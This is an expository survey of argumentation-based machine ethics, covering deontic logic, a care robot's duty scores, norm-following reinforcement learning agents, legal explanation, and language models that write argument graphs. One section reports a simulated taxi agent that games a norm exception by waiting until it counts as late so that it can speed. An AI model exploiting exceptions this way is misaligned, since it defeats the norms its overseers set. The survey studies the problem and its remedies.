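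Standard deontic logic shows how the bottom layer works. The engineer defines O(p) to be true in a situation if p is true in every ideal alternative to it. The principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden then amounts to assuming that at least one ideal alternative exists. If O(admit) and O(¬admit) are both true, the forum both admits and does not admit the applicant in every ideal alternative, so no ideal alternative can exist. The prover therefore finds a contradiction if the engineer keeps the assumption. Dropping it makes everything obligatory, because any statement is true throughout an empty set of alternatives.

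The engineer can then replace the bottom layer with a logic that tolerates conflict and run the same case again. Or they can keep the logic and replace the middle layer, for instance by swapping Ross's duties for Moore's single duty to produce the most good, and see which verdicts change. This helps show whether a surprising verdict comes from the ethical theory or the logic underneath it, but not which theory is right. No procedure can answer every question in higher-order logic, so in practice a prover may search indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues hope that non-specialists will be able to design normative theories this way. That seems optimistic, since a person who can edit a premise may still not understand why the prover's answer has changed.

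### What argumentation adds

| Method | Can it leave a conflict unresolved? | What must be ranked beforehand? | What can be proved? | How is an exception added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | No | Nothing, but conflicting duties are inconsistent | What follows from the duties | Rewrite the rule |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Yes, in many versions | Conflicting rules, to get a verdict | Which obligations follow | Add a rule and perhaps a priority |
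| SLEEC rules | Only by leaving out a response | Each exception against the rule it limits | That rules do not clash and a design obeys them | Add or rewrite a clause, then check again |
| ETHAN | Only as a tie | All the principles | That the agent's code follows the policy | Change the policy or the labels, then verify again |
| LogiKEy | Depends on the chosen logic | Depends on the chosen theory | What a theory implies | Edit a layer and rerun the prover |
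| Formal argumentation | Yes | Nothing to find the rival positions, but something to choose between them | Which arguments are accepted, and whether the conclusions are consistent | Add an argument and its attacks |

Other methods can therefore also represent an unresolved conflict, and software that uses argumentation still needs a ranking when it must act. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), for example, base the framework in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* on formal argumentation but still sort the moral principles into ranked classes beforehand.

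The graph's clearest advantage is in the last column. Suppose the forum begins to vet all its members, so that strangers no longer pose a danger, whether or not the block works. In the graph, the designer adds one argument that attacks R. R is then out, A is in, and the software admits the applicant despite the failed tests on file. In the SLEEC rule, under the translation by Troquard and colleagues, a new clause at the end would apply only where the block is on and has failed, so a forum with vetted members and no block would still refuse minors. The author has to change "minor" to "minor, and members not vetted". That is easy in a rule with four clauses, but much harder in one with forty that several people have edited. Under the other bracketing, the new clause would work at the end, but the earlier problem with the 40-year-old would return.

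The graph also keeps the reasons that were defeated. A SLEEC rule records that the forum refuses when the tests have failed, but a parent or an applicant who reads it cannot tell whether anyone considered the opposite answer. Someone could add the defeated reasons in a comment, but the program would not use them.

The other methods are better at assurance. A proof about ETHAN covers the running code, and the SLEEC tools can catch a missed deadline. Such guarantees are easiest to maintain when the rules stay fixed. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) consider fixed rules unrealistic. Their example is an environmental monitoring drone, for which the acceptable disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season and local opinion. They want systems to negotiate such preferences while running, within legal and safety limits. Dennis and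 Fisher suggest that a system whose values change could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any preference that looks contrary to ordinary ethics.

A designer can use both a graph and a proof. The forum graph depends on only a few facts, so a model checker could run an argumentation program on every combination of them and confirm, for example, that the program never admits a minor by relying on a block that has failed its tests.

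## Argument modules inside working agents

A proof that a program handles every combination of facts correctly assumes that the program already has the facts. A working agent has to obtain them itself, act on the verdict, and explain it to the people it affects. An error at any of these stages can spoil the result even if the program evaluates the arguments correctly.

### A robot whose patient refuses medication

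Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson designed the *value-driven agent*, which controls a robot that looks after an elderly person. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), Liao, Anderson and Anderson added an argumentation layer to the agent and worked through one decision in full. The robot has reminded a patient to take medication, and the patient has refused. The robot can remind the patient again, try to engage them, warn them that it will tell an overseer, notify the overseer at once, charge its battery, or go back to its waiting position.

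The robot reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no facts. Four of them are true here: it is time for the medication, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. A decision tree, which is a chain of questions leading from the facts to an output, then scores each action on seven duties. A score of 1 or 2 means that the action satisfies the duty to some extent or to a large one, and −1 or −2 means that it violates the duty to the same extent. Two of the duties, which concern lack of interaction and long immobility, score 0 for every action here. The other scores are:

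| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot compares two actions by subtracting one row from the other and checking the differences against a *principle* of ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

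Compared with waiting, warning scores 2 points higher on preventing harm and 1 higher on readiness, but 2 lower on doing good and 1 lower on autonomy. The seventh clause applies here because it requires an advantage of at least 1 point on preventing harm and allows a loss of up to 2 points on doing good. It ranks warning above both waiting and charging. Warning differs from notifying only in violating autonomy less, so the fifth clause ranks warning higher. The full order is warn, notify, wait, charge, engage, remind, so the robot warns the patient.

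The argumentation layer restates this comparison in assumption-based argumentation. For each of the four actions that satisfy at least one duty, the program assumes that the action's scores are acceptable and builds an argument for performing it. Each comparison between two of these actions adds an argument that attacks the argument for the less preferable action, which makes ten arguments in all. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, and every semantics gives the same extension, in which warning is the only accepted action. If someone asks why the robot did not go back to waiting, the program can cite the attack on waiting, whose premises are the scores and the seventh clause. Liao, Anderson and Anderson prove that the accepted actions are always the ones the robot's own sorting would put first, so the arguments explain the decision but do not influence it.

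A single point can change the decision. If the decision tree gave notifying a 2 for preventing harm, the seventh clause would rank notifying above warning, and the robot would report the patient immediately. The clause doesn't limit how much an action may violate autonomy, so one extra point for preventing harm outweighs any violation of autonomy on the scale.

### Learning a principle from ethicists

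The Andersons produced the principle, including its seventh clause, with GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts. The ethicists describe a pair of actions, score them on the relevant duties, and say which is preferable. They use only cases where they agree on the features, the scores and the verdict. When two cases contradict each other, they resolve this by adding a duty or refining a scale.

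GenEth uses a technique called inductive logic programming. It starts with the lowest possible minimums, which would make any action preferable to any other. It then raises selected minimums until the principle no longer approves any comparison that the ethicists rejected, while ensuring that every comparison they approved still passes at least one clause. Ross thought that no principle leads from conflicting duties to a verdict. GenEth offers a practical substitute by inferring a principle from verdicts that people have already reached.

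The finished principle is consistent with every training case, but it may not give a sensible verdict on a new one. GenEth raises a minimum only when a rejected comparison requires it. The missing limit on autonomy may therefore reflect what the ethicists believe, or perhaps nobody entered a case in which a small gain in safety failed to justify a serious intrusion. A patient cannot learn which from the explanation, because the argumentation layer does not record the cases behind each clause. Liao, Anderson and Anderson leave recording them to future work.

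### Where errors enter

| Stage | What the robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Registers a refusal | The patient said "later", or has already taken the pill. |
| Facts | Fills in ten yes-or-no facts | No fact covers a patient who refuses because the last dose made them sick. |
| Scores | Runs the decision tree | One score is a point too high. |
| Evaluation | Applies the ten clauses | No training case taught the program a needed limit. |
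| Action | Gives the warning | The patient does not hear it, or takes it as a threat. |
| Explanation | Cites scores and a clause | The patient learns that autonomy scored −1 but not why. |

Argumentation can catch some sensor errors. In a second example, the robot's sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. Under one rule, a low battery is not fully charged. Under another, a fully charged battery is not low, provided the battery is normal. The robot also has a report that the battery is abnormal, so the second rule does not apply, and the program accepts that the battery is low. Charging now scores 2 on readiness, but the robot still warns the patient first. This check relies on two readings contradicting each other, so it would not stop a false report of a refusal, which would contradict nothing, from affecting the scores.

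Some uncertainty would remain even with better sensors. Autili and colleagues point to uncertainty about what people value, how an abstract principle applies to a concrete situation, and what the long-term ethical consequences of an action will be. The whole numbers in a decision tree conceal this uncertainty. For example, it is hard to see why returning to a waiting position should count as doing good to someone who has just refused medicine.

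### Judging an agent that learns

The robot looks up its scores and compares them. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Arguments can be part of this feedback. Benoît Alcaraz and collaborators first used them this way in a framework called AJAR, in which each moral value has its own judge. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes how AJAR works.

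An AJAR judge has a graph of arguments about whether the agent's last action served one value. For environmental sustainability, "low emissions" counts in favour and "high emissions" counts against. A neutral argument, "not often activated", attacks "high emissions". The judge keeps the arguments that apply to the current situation and computes the grounded extension to find which of them are accepted. Its score is the number of accepted arguments in favour divided by the total number accepted in favour or against, or ½ if there are none of either kind. AJAR combines all the judges' scores with the reward for the agent's ordinary task.

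Counting arguments makes the score depend on how the designer words them. One argument on each side gives ½, but if the designer splits the favourable one in two, the score rises to ⅔ although the action is the same. Alcaraz objects that AJAR lets a large enough task reward make up for bad behaviour. This does not suit norms that are meant to bind, though it may suit ethical compromises.

Alcaraz's newer system, π-NoCCHIO, therefore keeps the two kinds of feedback apart. Each norm is itself an argument, and its exceptions attack it. Models of several stakeholders supply the exceptions, as in the Jiminy advisor. Suppose that a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road to pick up a customer, with an almost empty car park nearby:

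parking nearby → vehicle is a taxi → no stopping on the road

The taxi company supplies the middle argument, which would excuse the stop, and the police supply the left one. The graph has the same shape as G → S → R in the forum case. The norm is accepted and the taxi has broken it, so the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

The agent learns two estimates for every action, the reward it can expect and the violations it can expect. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the most rewarding of those. Alcaraz illustrates the choice with these numbers:

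| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on to the car park at 50 km/h. An agent that subtracted a penalty of 30 for each violation would have stopped on the road, because stopping would have scored 70 and driving on 60.

Alcaraz also tested a more tolerant agent, which considers every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest and picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose that one action has a reward of 10 and no expected violations, another has 15 and 0.2, and a third has 20 and 1. With a margin of 0.3, the tolerant agent picks the second. If the 0.2 means a one-in-five chance of a single violation, the agent has accepted that risk for 5 more points of reward. Somebody has to choose the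 margin, which limits how many extra expected violations the agent will accept for a higher reward.

### Results in the taxi worlds

Alcaraz compared the strict and the tolerant agent in four small simulated worlds. Each world is a grid of road, pavement and wall, and the first three share a ten-by-ten map. The agent drives a taxi, which can move slowly or fast in four directions. It earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses 1 point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot. The agent loses 5 points for picking up the one at the parking spot, because of the extra delay. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The agents trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

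| World | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | The basic version | The agent avoids violations and scores 77, where the best possible score without a violation is 79. |
| Taxi-B | Time costs nothing until a passenger is on board, and picking one up earns a bonus | The agent avoids violations and reaches the maximum of 140.5. |
| Taxi-C | A simulated operator sometimes enforces the speed limit even when an exception applies | The agent obeys the limit when the operator enforces it. |
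| Taxi-D | A short stretch of pavement offers a shortcut | The strict agent avoids the shortcut. The tolerant agent takes it, for a higher reward and one violation. |

The agent falls two points short in Taxi-A because it takes an unnecessary step back before picking up its passenger. It does this because the exception for taxis does not apply in the morning, and the agent cannot tell exactly when morning ends.

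These results show that the strict agent can come close to the best lawful score. They are weaker evidence of how much reward the agent loses by obeying the norms, because Alcaraz did not run an agent without norms in the same worlds and gives no figure for the extra reward in Taxi-D. Evaluating the arguments is fast. Computing the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about six milliseconds on average.

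### Manufacturing an exception

The agent got a perfect score in Taxi-B by exploiting an exception to the speed limit. The exception applies to a taxi that is running late, and the system assumes a taxi is late whenever it has a passenger in the evening. Instead of fetching its passenger promptly, the agent waited for evening and then drove fast. This did not count as a violation because the exception defeated the speed limit whenever the agent exceeded it.

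Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it with people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they could go outside. Argumentation is particularly vulnerable to it because a graph represents that the taxi is late but not why, so an agent that can change the facts can produce whichever attacking argument it needs. If forum software earned rewards for admissions and scheduled the tests of its own message block, it could learn to postpone those tests, because S stands until a failed test adds G to the record.

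Alcaraz's remedy makes the agent track its own part in creating an exception. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The simplest version minimises violations first, then breaches excused by an exception the agent itself created, and only then maximises reward. In one of six test cases, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it lingers at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases. The simplest version of the remedy did so in four, a second version in five, and the most elaborate in all six. The cases are tiny, and Alcaraz wrote both the cases and the standard of correct behaviour, so the perfect result is modest evidence. The remedy does not cover cases where two agents create exceptions for each other.

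### From an accepted argument to a dialogue

An admissible set contains a reply to every attack on its members, so a program can turn it into a dialogue by presenting each attack as an objection and looking up the reply. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, provide a case on which to try this. A customer called Chris reports an unauthorised payment. The bank refunds the money but then demands it back, because its records show correct authentication, and Chris sues. There are nine arguments, each with a value:

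- C1: Chris deserves a full refund (customer protection).
- C2: The bank failed to protect the account (customer protection).
- C3: The bank's security was too weak (security).
- C4: The bank failed to notice that the payment was suspicious (security).
- C5: Someone hacked the account (customer protection).
- B1: The bank is not liable (fairness).
- B2: The bank repeatedly warned Chris about phishing (compliance with the law).
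- B3: The payment was correctly authenticated (fairness).
- B4: Chris carelessly shared the login details (due diligence).

B1, B3 and B4 attack C1. C1, C2 and C3 attack B1, while B2 attacks C2, C4 attacks B3, and B4 and C5 attack each other. The court ranks customer protection first, followed by compliance, fairness, security and due diligence. The replies to the bank's objections depend on whether the program applies this ranking:

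| Objection to the refund | Reply without the ranking | Reply with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is not liable. | Its security was too weak. | Customer protection matters more than fairness. |
| The payment was authenticated. | The bank should have noticed that it was suspicious. | Customer protection matters more than fairness. |
| Chris shared the login details. | Someone hacked the account, though the bank disputes this. | Customer protection matters more than due diligence. |

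The middle column reads like a real legal argument and shows that, without the ranking, the refund depends on whether Chris was hacked or careless. With the ranking, Chris wins, and every reply consists of the ranking. C1 would be accepted even if Chris had offered no other argument. Prajescu and Confalonieri find it interesting that the favoured party is visible from the start, though this would probably alarm a bank's lawyer.

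The trouble comes partly from the labels. Whether someone hacked the account is a question of fact, but the program accepts that it happened because customer protection outranks due diligence. If the designer follows Bench-Capon's rule about truth and labels C5 and B4 as factual, the refund again depends on whether someone hacked the account.

Prajescu and Confalonieri also report the wrong set of accepted arguments. They write that B1 and B3 defeat C3 and C4, but neither B1 nor B3 attacks C3 or C4. The attacks come from C3 and C4, and they fail because security ranks below fairness. By the definition of defeat, C3, C4, B2 and B3 are all accepted along with C1, C2 and C5. The refund stands, but an explanation based on the published set would suggest that the court had rejected the complaint about weak security, even though nothing had refuted it.

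### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

A convincing dialogue may have little to do with how a system reached its decision. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, compare this with legal theorists' distinction between discovery, which is how a judge reaches a conclusion, and justification, which is the public case for it. A knowledge-based system can build its explanation from the inferences that produced the answer, but for an opaque learned system, someone has to construct the argument as "a parallel exercise", meant to mimic an inference that nobody can see.

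The care robot's arguments are faithful in this sense because they use the same scores and clauses as the sorting procedure. But they give no information about the learned decision tree behind them.

π-NoCCHIO is further from its reasons. The stakeholders' models take part only in training. Afterwards the engineers can remove them, which keeps each stakeholder's reasoning private, and the agent acts on its learned estimates alone. After an accident, an investigator can reconnect the models and find out which norms applied. That shows whether the agent broke a norm, but it does not establish why it acted. In Taxi-B, such a reconstruction would report that the speed limit did not apply because the taxi was late. The statement is true, and it leaves out that the agent had waited in order to be late.

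A better test is to change an argument's status, which should change the action if the argument contributed to it. Taxi-C comes close to such a test, because the agent obeyed the speed limit when the simulated operator switched the exception off. This is reasonable evidence that the agent's driving depends on the norm's status, but not that it depends on any particular stakeholder's argument for the norm.

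Another option is to use the reasons while the agent runs. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) derive obligations from an ordered set of reasons and use them as a *shield*, a component that restricts which actions a learning agent may take. A *moral judge* corrects the reasons and their order case by case. In an example from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the judge first teaches an agent to prioritize rescuing people from the water over taking care not to push anyone off a bridge, and later feedback reverses that order. An explanation drawn from the shield accurately states why an action was forbidden, but the agent still chooses among the permitted actions based on what it has learned.

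Rotolo and Sartor observe that a rational reconstruction of a judge's decision rests on a principle of charity, the assumption that reasons led to the decision. People have some grounds for assuming this about a judge, who must defend the reasons in public and may change the decision if they prove indefensible. They have no such grounds for an agent that has learned from rewards until somebody has tested it.

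### Evidence from users and from outside simulations

Persuasive explanations can do harm if they are unfaithful, so their effect on users matters. Liao, Anderson and Anderson rely on a 1995 study of expert systems by Ye and Johnson, which compared three kinds of explanation: a trace of the steps, a justification of the conclusion, and an account of the overall strategy. Justifications changed users' attitudes towards the system the most. That is welcome when the system is right, but the finding does not indicate whether justifications help people notice when it is wrong. Researchers could test this by showing users correct and incorrect decisions, each with its argument, and counting how many of the incorrect ones they reject. Prajescu and Confalonieri call for studies of how lawyers and laypeople interact with such systems, and their own four legal examples are worked out on paper.

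The value-driven agent has gone furthest beyond simulation, whereas Alcaraz's results on norms all come from simulated worlds. In 2018 the Andersons and Vincent Berenz described building the agent in both a virtual and a physical robot. The argumentation layer came later, and Liao, Anderson and Anderson support it with proofs and worked examples, not trials with patients. The physical robot shows that the software can run on real sensors and motors, but not how often it would mistake a patient's hesitation for a refusal, which a hospital would also want to know.

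### What an affected person can challenge

In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2024), Aijaz proposes five grounds for challenging a machine that makes moral decisions. The machine may violate an ethical theory or standard, rely on false or missing information, be unable to explain itself, fail in practice, or leave people unable to correct and override it. The proposal is conceptual, and Aijaz concedes that such a system may make millions of decisions before anyone manages to contest one.

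An argumentation system lets the objector be more specific, but some objections have far more effect than others. Suppose that the bank challenges the decision to refund Chris:

| What the bank disputes | Its objection | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Nobody hacked the account. | None |
| An attack | The claim about authentication should also defeat the claim that the payment looked suspicious. | None |
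| A label | Hacking and carelessness are questions of fact, not of value. | The refund depends on what happened. |
| The ranking | Fairness should come first. | The bank wins. |

Even proof that Chris was careless would not help the bank, because due diligence ranks last. If the bank ran the software and ranked fairness first, proof of the hack would not help Chris either. A right to correct the facts therefore helps people little when the ranking decides the case regardless of the facts. They also need to see the labels and the ranking, and to have someone with the authority to change them.

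Some of these challenges are slow in the learning systems. The care robot's patient can dispute a fact but not a clause of the principle, because Liao, Anderson and Anderson treat only the actions' scores as assumptions that arguments can attack. Changing a clause requires collecting new cases and running GenEth again. In π-NoCCHIO, adding an exception requires further training. An operator can switch an existing norm on or off while the agent runs, but an attacker could exploit this ability, so Alcaraz suggests preventing operators from switching the most sensitive norms.

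As Prajescu and Confalonieri summarise it, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or a contract, and the person concerned can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Many lawyers infer a right to an explanation from these provisions, though the regulation does not state one outright. Article 86 of the AI Act explicitly entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions that rely on high-risk systems and significantly affect them. Prajescu and Confalonieri expected it to apply from August 2027, but the Act as published in 2024 set August 2026 for most of its provisions, so it is worth checking the current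 timetable before relying on Article 86.

Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that argumentation fits these laws better than other methods because people can challenge its explanations. They say nobody can challenge explanations based on rules or past cases. That claim is too strong, since lawyers routinely challenge rules and precedents. An argument constructed afterwards to mimic a learned system would also hardly count as information about "the logic involved", even if it were easy to dispute.

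The 15-year-old whom the forum refuses may get little from either law. A peer-support forum does not obviously belong in the high-risk category, so Article 86 may not apply. Article 22 would apply only if the software decided alone and the refusal had a significant effect on the applicant, who could reasonably argue that it did. If a moderator genuinely makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the applicant already has the human decision it would have let them request. The operator can still choose to show the applicant the four arguments, the ranking that decided between them, and the name of someone who can reconsider the refusal.

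## Language models as authors of the arguments

In almost all the systems described so far, people wrote the arguments, or wrote the norms and rules that a program used to build them. This is slow, and it limits a system to considerations that somebody foresaw. A language model can read an application in ordinary English and produce arguments about it within seconds. Several research groups therefore use a model to write and rate the arguments, and a formal procedure to reach the verdict.

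Some of these systems start from human-written text. *An Informal Logic LLM-Based Argumentation Framework*, for example, describes one that breaks a passage into premises and conclusions and links them by support, attack and undercut. In others, the model generates the arguments itself.

### From a claim to a number

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that invents arguments in order to decide whether a claim is true. It works like this:

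1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt tells it to decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two.
3. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid and bears on its target. The answer is the argument's *base score*.
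4. A formula combines the base scores, starting with the outermost arguments. The claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

The formula, called DF-QuAD, gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of a label such as "in" or "out". Let *b* be an argument's base score, *a* the combined strength of its attackers and *s* the combined strength of its supporters. Then:

- strength = *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*), if the attackers are at least as strong
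- strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*), if the supporters are stronger

The strengths of several attackers, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, combine into 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…, and the strengths of supporters combine in the same way.

The paper's example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model rates the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. The formula would give only 0.575 if the claim started at a neutral 0.5. To reach 0.75, the claim has to start at about 0.71, so most of the final score must have come from the model's rating of the claim before any arguments.

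For the forum case, let the claim be "the forum should admit the applicant", with a neutral starting score. The need for support (A) supports the claim, and the danger from strangers (R) attacks it. Suppose the model rates A at 0.8, R at 0.7, and both the message block (S) and the failed tests (G) at 0.9.

| Arguments | Final strength of R | Final strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
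| A, R | 0.70 | 0.55 | Admit |
| A, R, S | 0.07 | 0.87 | Admit |
| A, R, S, G | 0.64 | 0.58 | Admit |
| A, R, S, G, with R rated 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.49 | Refuse |

The formula removes the deadlock between A and R by subtracting one from the other. A point of danger offsets a point of need, just as the care robot traded off risk against refusal. The last two rows differ only in the model's rating of R, and any rating above about 0.88 leads to refusal.

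The depth of the graph also matters. G is three steps from the claim, but the deeper version stops after two, so the failed tests could enter only as support for R, and only if the model included them.

Some later systems allow several attackers on one argument, so the verdict depends on wording, as AJAR's scores did. With only A and R, the claim scores 0.55. If the model describes the same danger from strangers in two ways and rates each description at 0.7, the ratings combine into 0.91, the claim falls to 0.445 and the forum refuses.

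### Accuracy against plain prompting

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models, all now old, on sets of 500 claims. Accuracy was similar with and without the arguments, provided the model also rated the claim itself. In an extra test on medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. With one argument on each side, its accuracy was 83% when GPT-4o supplied the claim's starting score and 74% when that score was set to 0.5.

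Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, repeated the comparison with a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The task was to predict the outcomes of real debates, including US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting pages. Direct prompting was right in 74.4% of 2,186 instances. The method of Freedman and colleagues, with a neutral start, was right in 65.7% at depth one and 64.6% at depth two.

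Their own method, Qnt-Arg, did better. It writes one argument from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, and rates the argument separately from its link to the claim. The claim's starting score comes from a second model designed to choose between fixed answers. Qnt-Arg reached 78.4%, but the second model alone reached 77.0%. With a neutral starting score, Qnt-Arg fell to 74.8%, about the same as direct prompting. The arguments helped most when the second model had low confidence. When its confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

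In one comparison, Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph, with all the scores and the starting opinion, and asked it for the answer. It was right 75.1% of the time, so the formula made better use of the graph than the model did. All these tasks have an answer key, however, so the results don't show whether the formula would improve a moral verdict.

In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) have a model build a general argument graph for each option from policy documents, then reuse it across cases. Each argument has a condition that says which cases it applies to. For a new case, the model only extracts the facts, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions fail. They tested this on treatments for a brain tumour, with 360 invented patients and rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The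 best version matched the rules in 88.2% of judgements and the worst in 44%, compared with 87.8% and 86.3% for two models prompted directly.

Dejl and colleagues think the results vary so much because a fault in a shared graph affects every later case. A correction also carries over to later cases, which would suit the forum. The operator could publish one admissions graph, and a parent who found a mistake in it could get it fixed for everyone.

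### A correct verdict from an incomplete graph

The formal step guarantees that the verdict follows from the graph, so anyone with the same arguments, links and scores can recompute it. Freedman and colleagues also prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of one on the other side never increases it. In one of their examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changes the verdict from false to true. Someone who objects to a chatbot's answer in conversation has no such guarantee about how the objection will affect it.

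The guarantee does not cover how the model chose the arguments. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) examined the reasoning that four models wrote about 100 everyday dilemmas. Depending on the model, up to 31% of the answers named at most one person with a stake in the outcome, and up to 72% mentioned no uncertainty before recommending an action. A graph built from such an answer might contain the applicant's need and nothing about the parents or the other members. A prompt that required the model to list stakeholders and unknowns reduced the share of answers with at most one stakeholder to below 1%, and the share with no uncertainty to between 1% and 24%. This improvement is easy to make, though a list of stakeholders can still omit someone.

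Yu and colleagues suggest using critical questions to improve chatbots, which often present falsehoods as facts. Dejl and colleagues similarly gave models a scheme for medical arguments with three critical questions. With one of their models, this raised agreement with the oncologist's rules from 69% to 80% in shallow graphs but lowered it from 85% to 70% in deeper ones, so designers can't assume that adding good critical questions will improve a graph.

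Models also have trouble deciding how many claims an argument contains. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the premises of philosophical arguments and asked for the conclusions, or the reverse. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, rewarding expected claims and penalizing extra ones. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, partly because they often listed three to six conclusions where the answer key had one. Five newer models reached 0.65 to 0.68 when each was given the instructions that suited it best, such as how many premises to give. Kierans and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, but extra claims are a serious problem for a formula in which every additional attacker strengthens the attack.

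Removing the source text barely lowered the models' scores, and often raised them. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. What a model has learned would help it state Kant's view of promises, but wouldn't include the fact that this forum's message block failed last week.

One model usually writes both sides, and it may not argue them equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the finding in its title. A model that already favours refusal may write a strong version of R and a weak version of A, then rate R higher. A reader of the graph would see only the arguments and their scores, with no sign that a better case for admission existed.

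### Training a model on its own moral arguments

A model trained to argue well might supply better graphs. To test whether it would also judge better, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on its own moral argumentation.

A larger model extracted the dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and encoded each one as a situation and two duties. A logic solver then checked that someone in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed. The researchers posed each of those 156 from five ethical standpoints, including Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and the ethics of care, which made 780 prompts.

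For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers. It then compared all 28 pairs for quality of argument, in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. Training rewarded answers that won and penalized those that were longer than the others. It applied only to the visible answers, not to the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

The model judged arguments reasonably well to begin with. Excluding pairs of arguments on which it had no consistent preference, it agreed with human raters 93% of the time where their preference was strongest and 55% of the time where they were nearly indifferent.

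Training changed how the answers sounded. "Must" and "should" became more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. This happened under all five ethical standpoints, so the model had learned a style and not a doctrine. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested it on dilemmas, advice posts and fables that it had not trained on:

| What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
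| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Advice accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the model became more decisive. The evidence that it became easier to sway is narrower, since it accepted users' framing more often but sided with the storyteller about as often as before. The rise in the third row is small, and the model scored those answers itself. When a larger model scored the same answers, the rise was 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0), though the two models' scores often differed on individual answers.

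A further test without training found a much larger effect. With four worked examples in its prompt, the original model changed its verdicts with the order in only 2.1% of cases and sided with the storyteller less often, in 26.8%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model that has to reach a verdict uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's message.

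The experiments covered only one size of model, so larger models may behave differently, and each version was trained only once. Two variants, one trained on synthetic dilemmas and one whose training also adjusted the private reasoning, became about as stable under reordering as the main version, but both sided with the storyteller more often.

Suppose the 15-year-old's application mentions that the forum blocks messages from strangers. A model that follows this framing will write S and may omit G. Given a letter from a worried parent about the same child, it could produce a graph with G but without A. The formula would correctly compute the verdict for each graph. An engineer who tested the system by swapping "admit" and "refuse" in the prompt would find it stable and could miss the effect of the framing.

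The logic solver has a similar limit. It proves that two duties conflict, but the encoding treats both as absolute and cannot express that one outweighs the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore left the model to resolve each dilemma by judging the arguments itself, without a formal check.

### Values in generated debates

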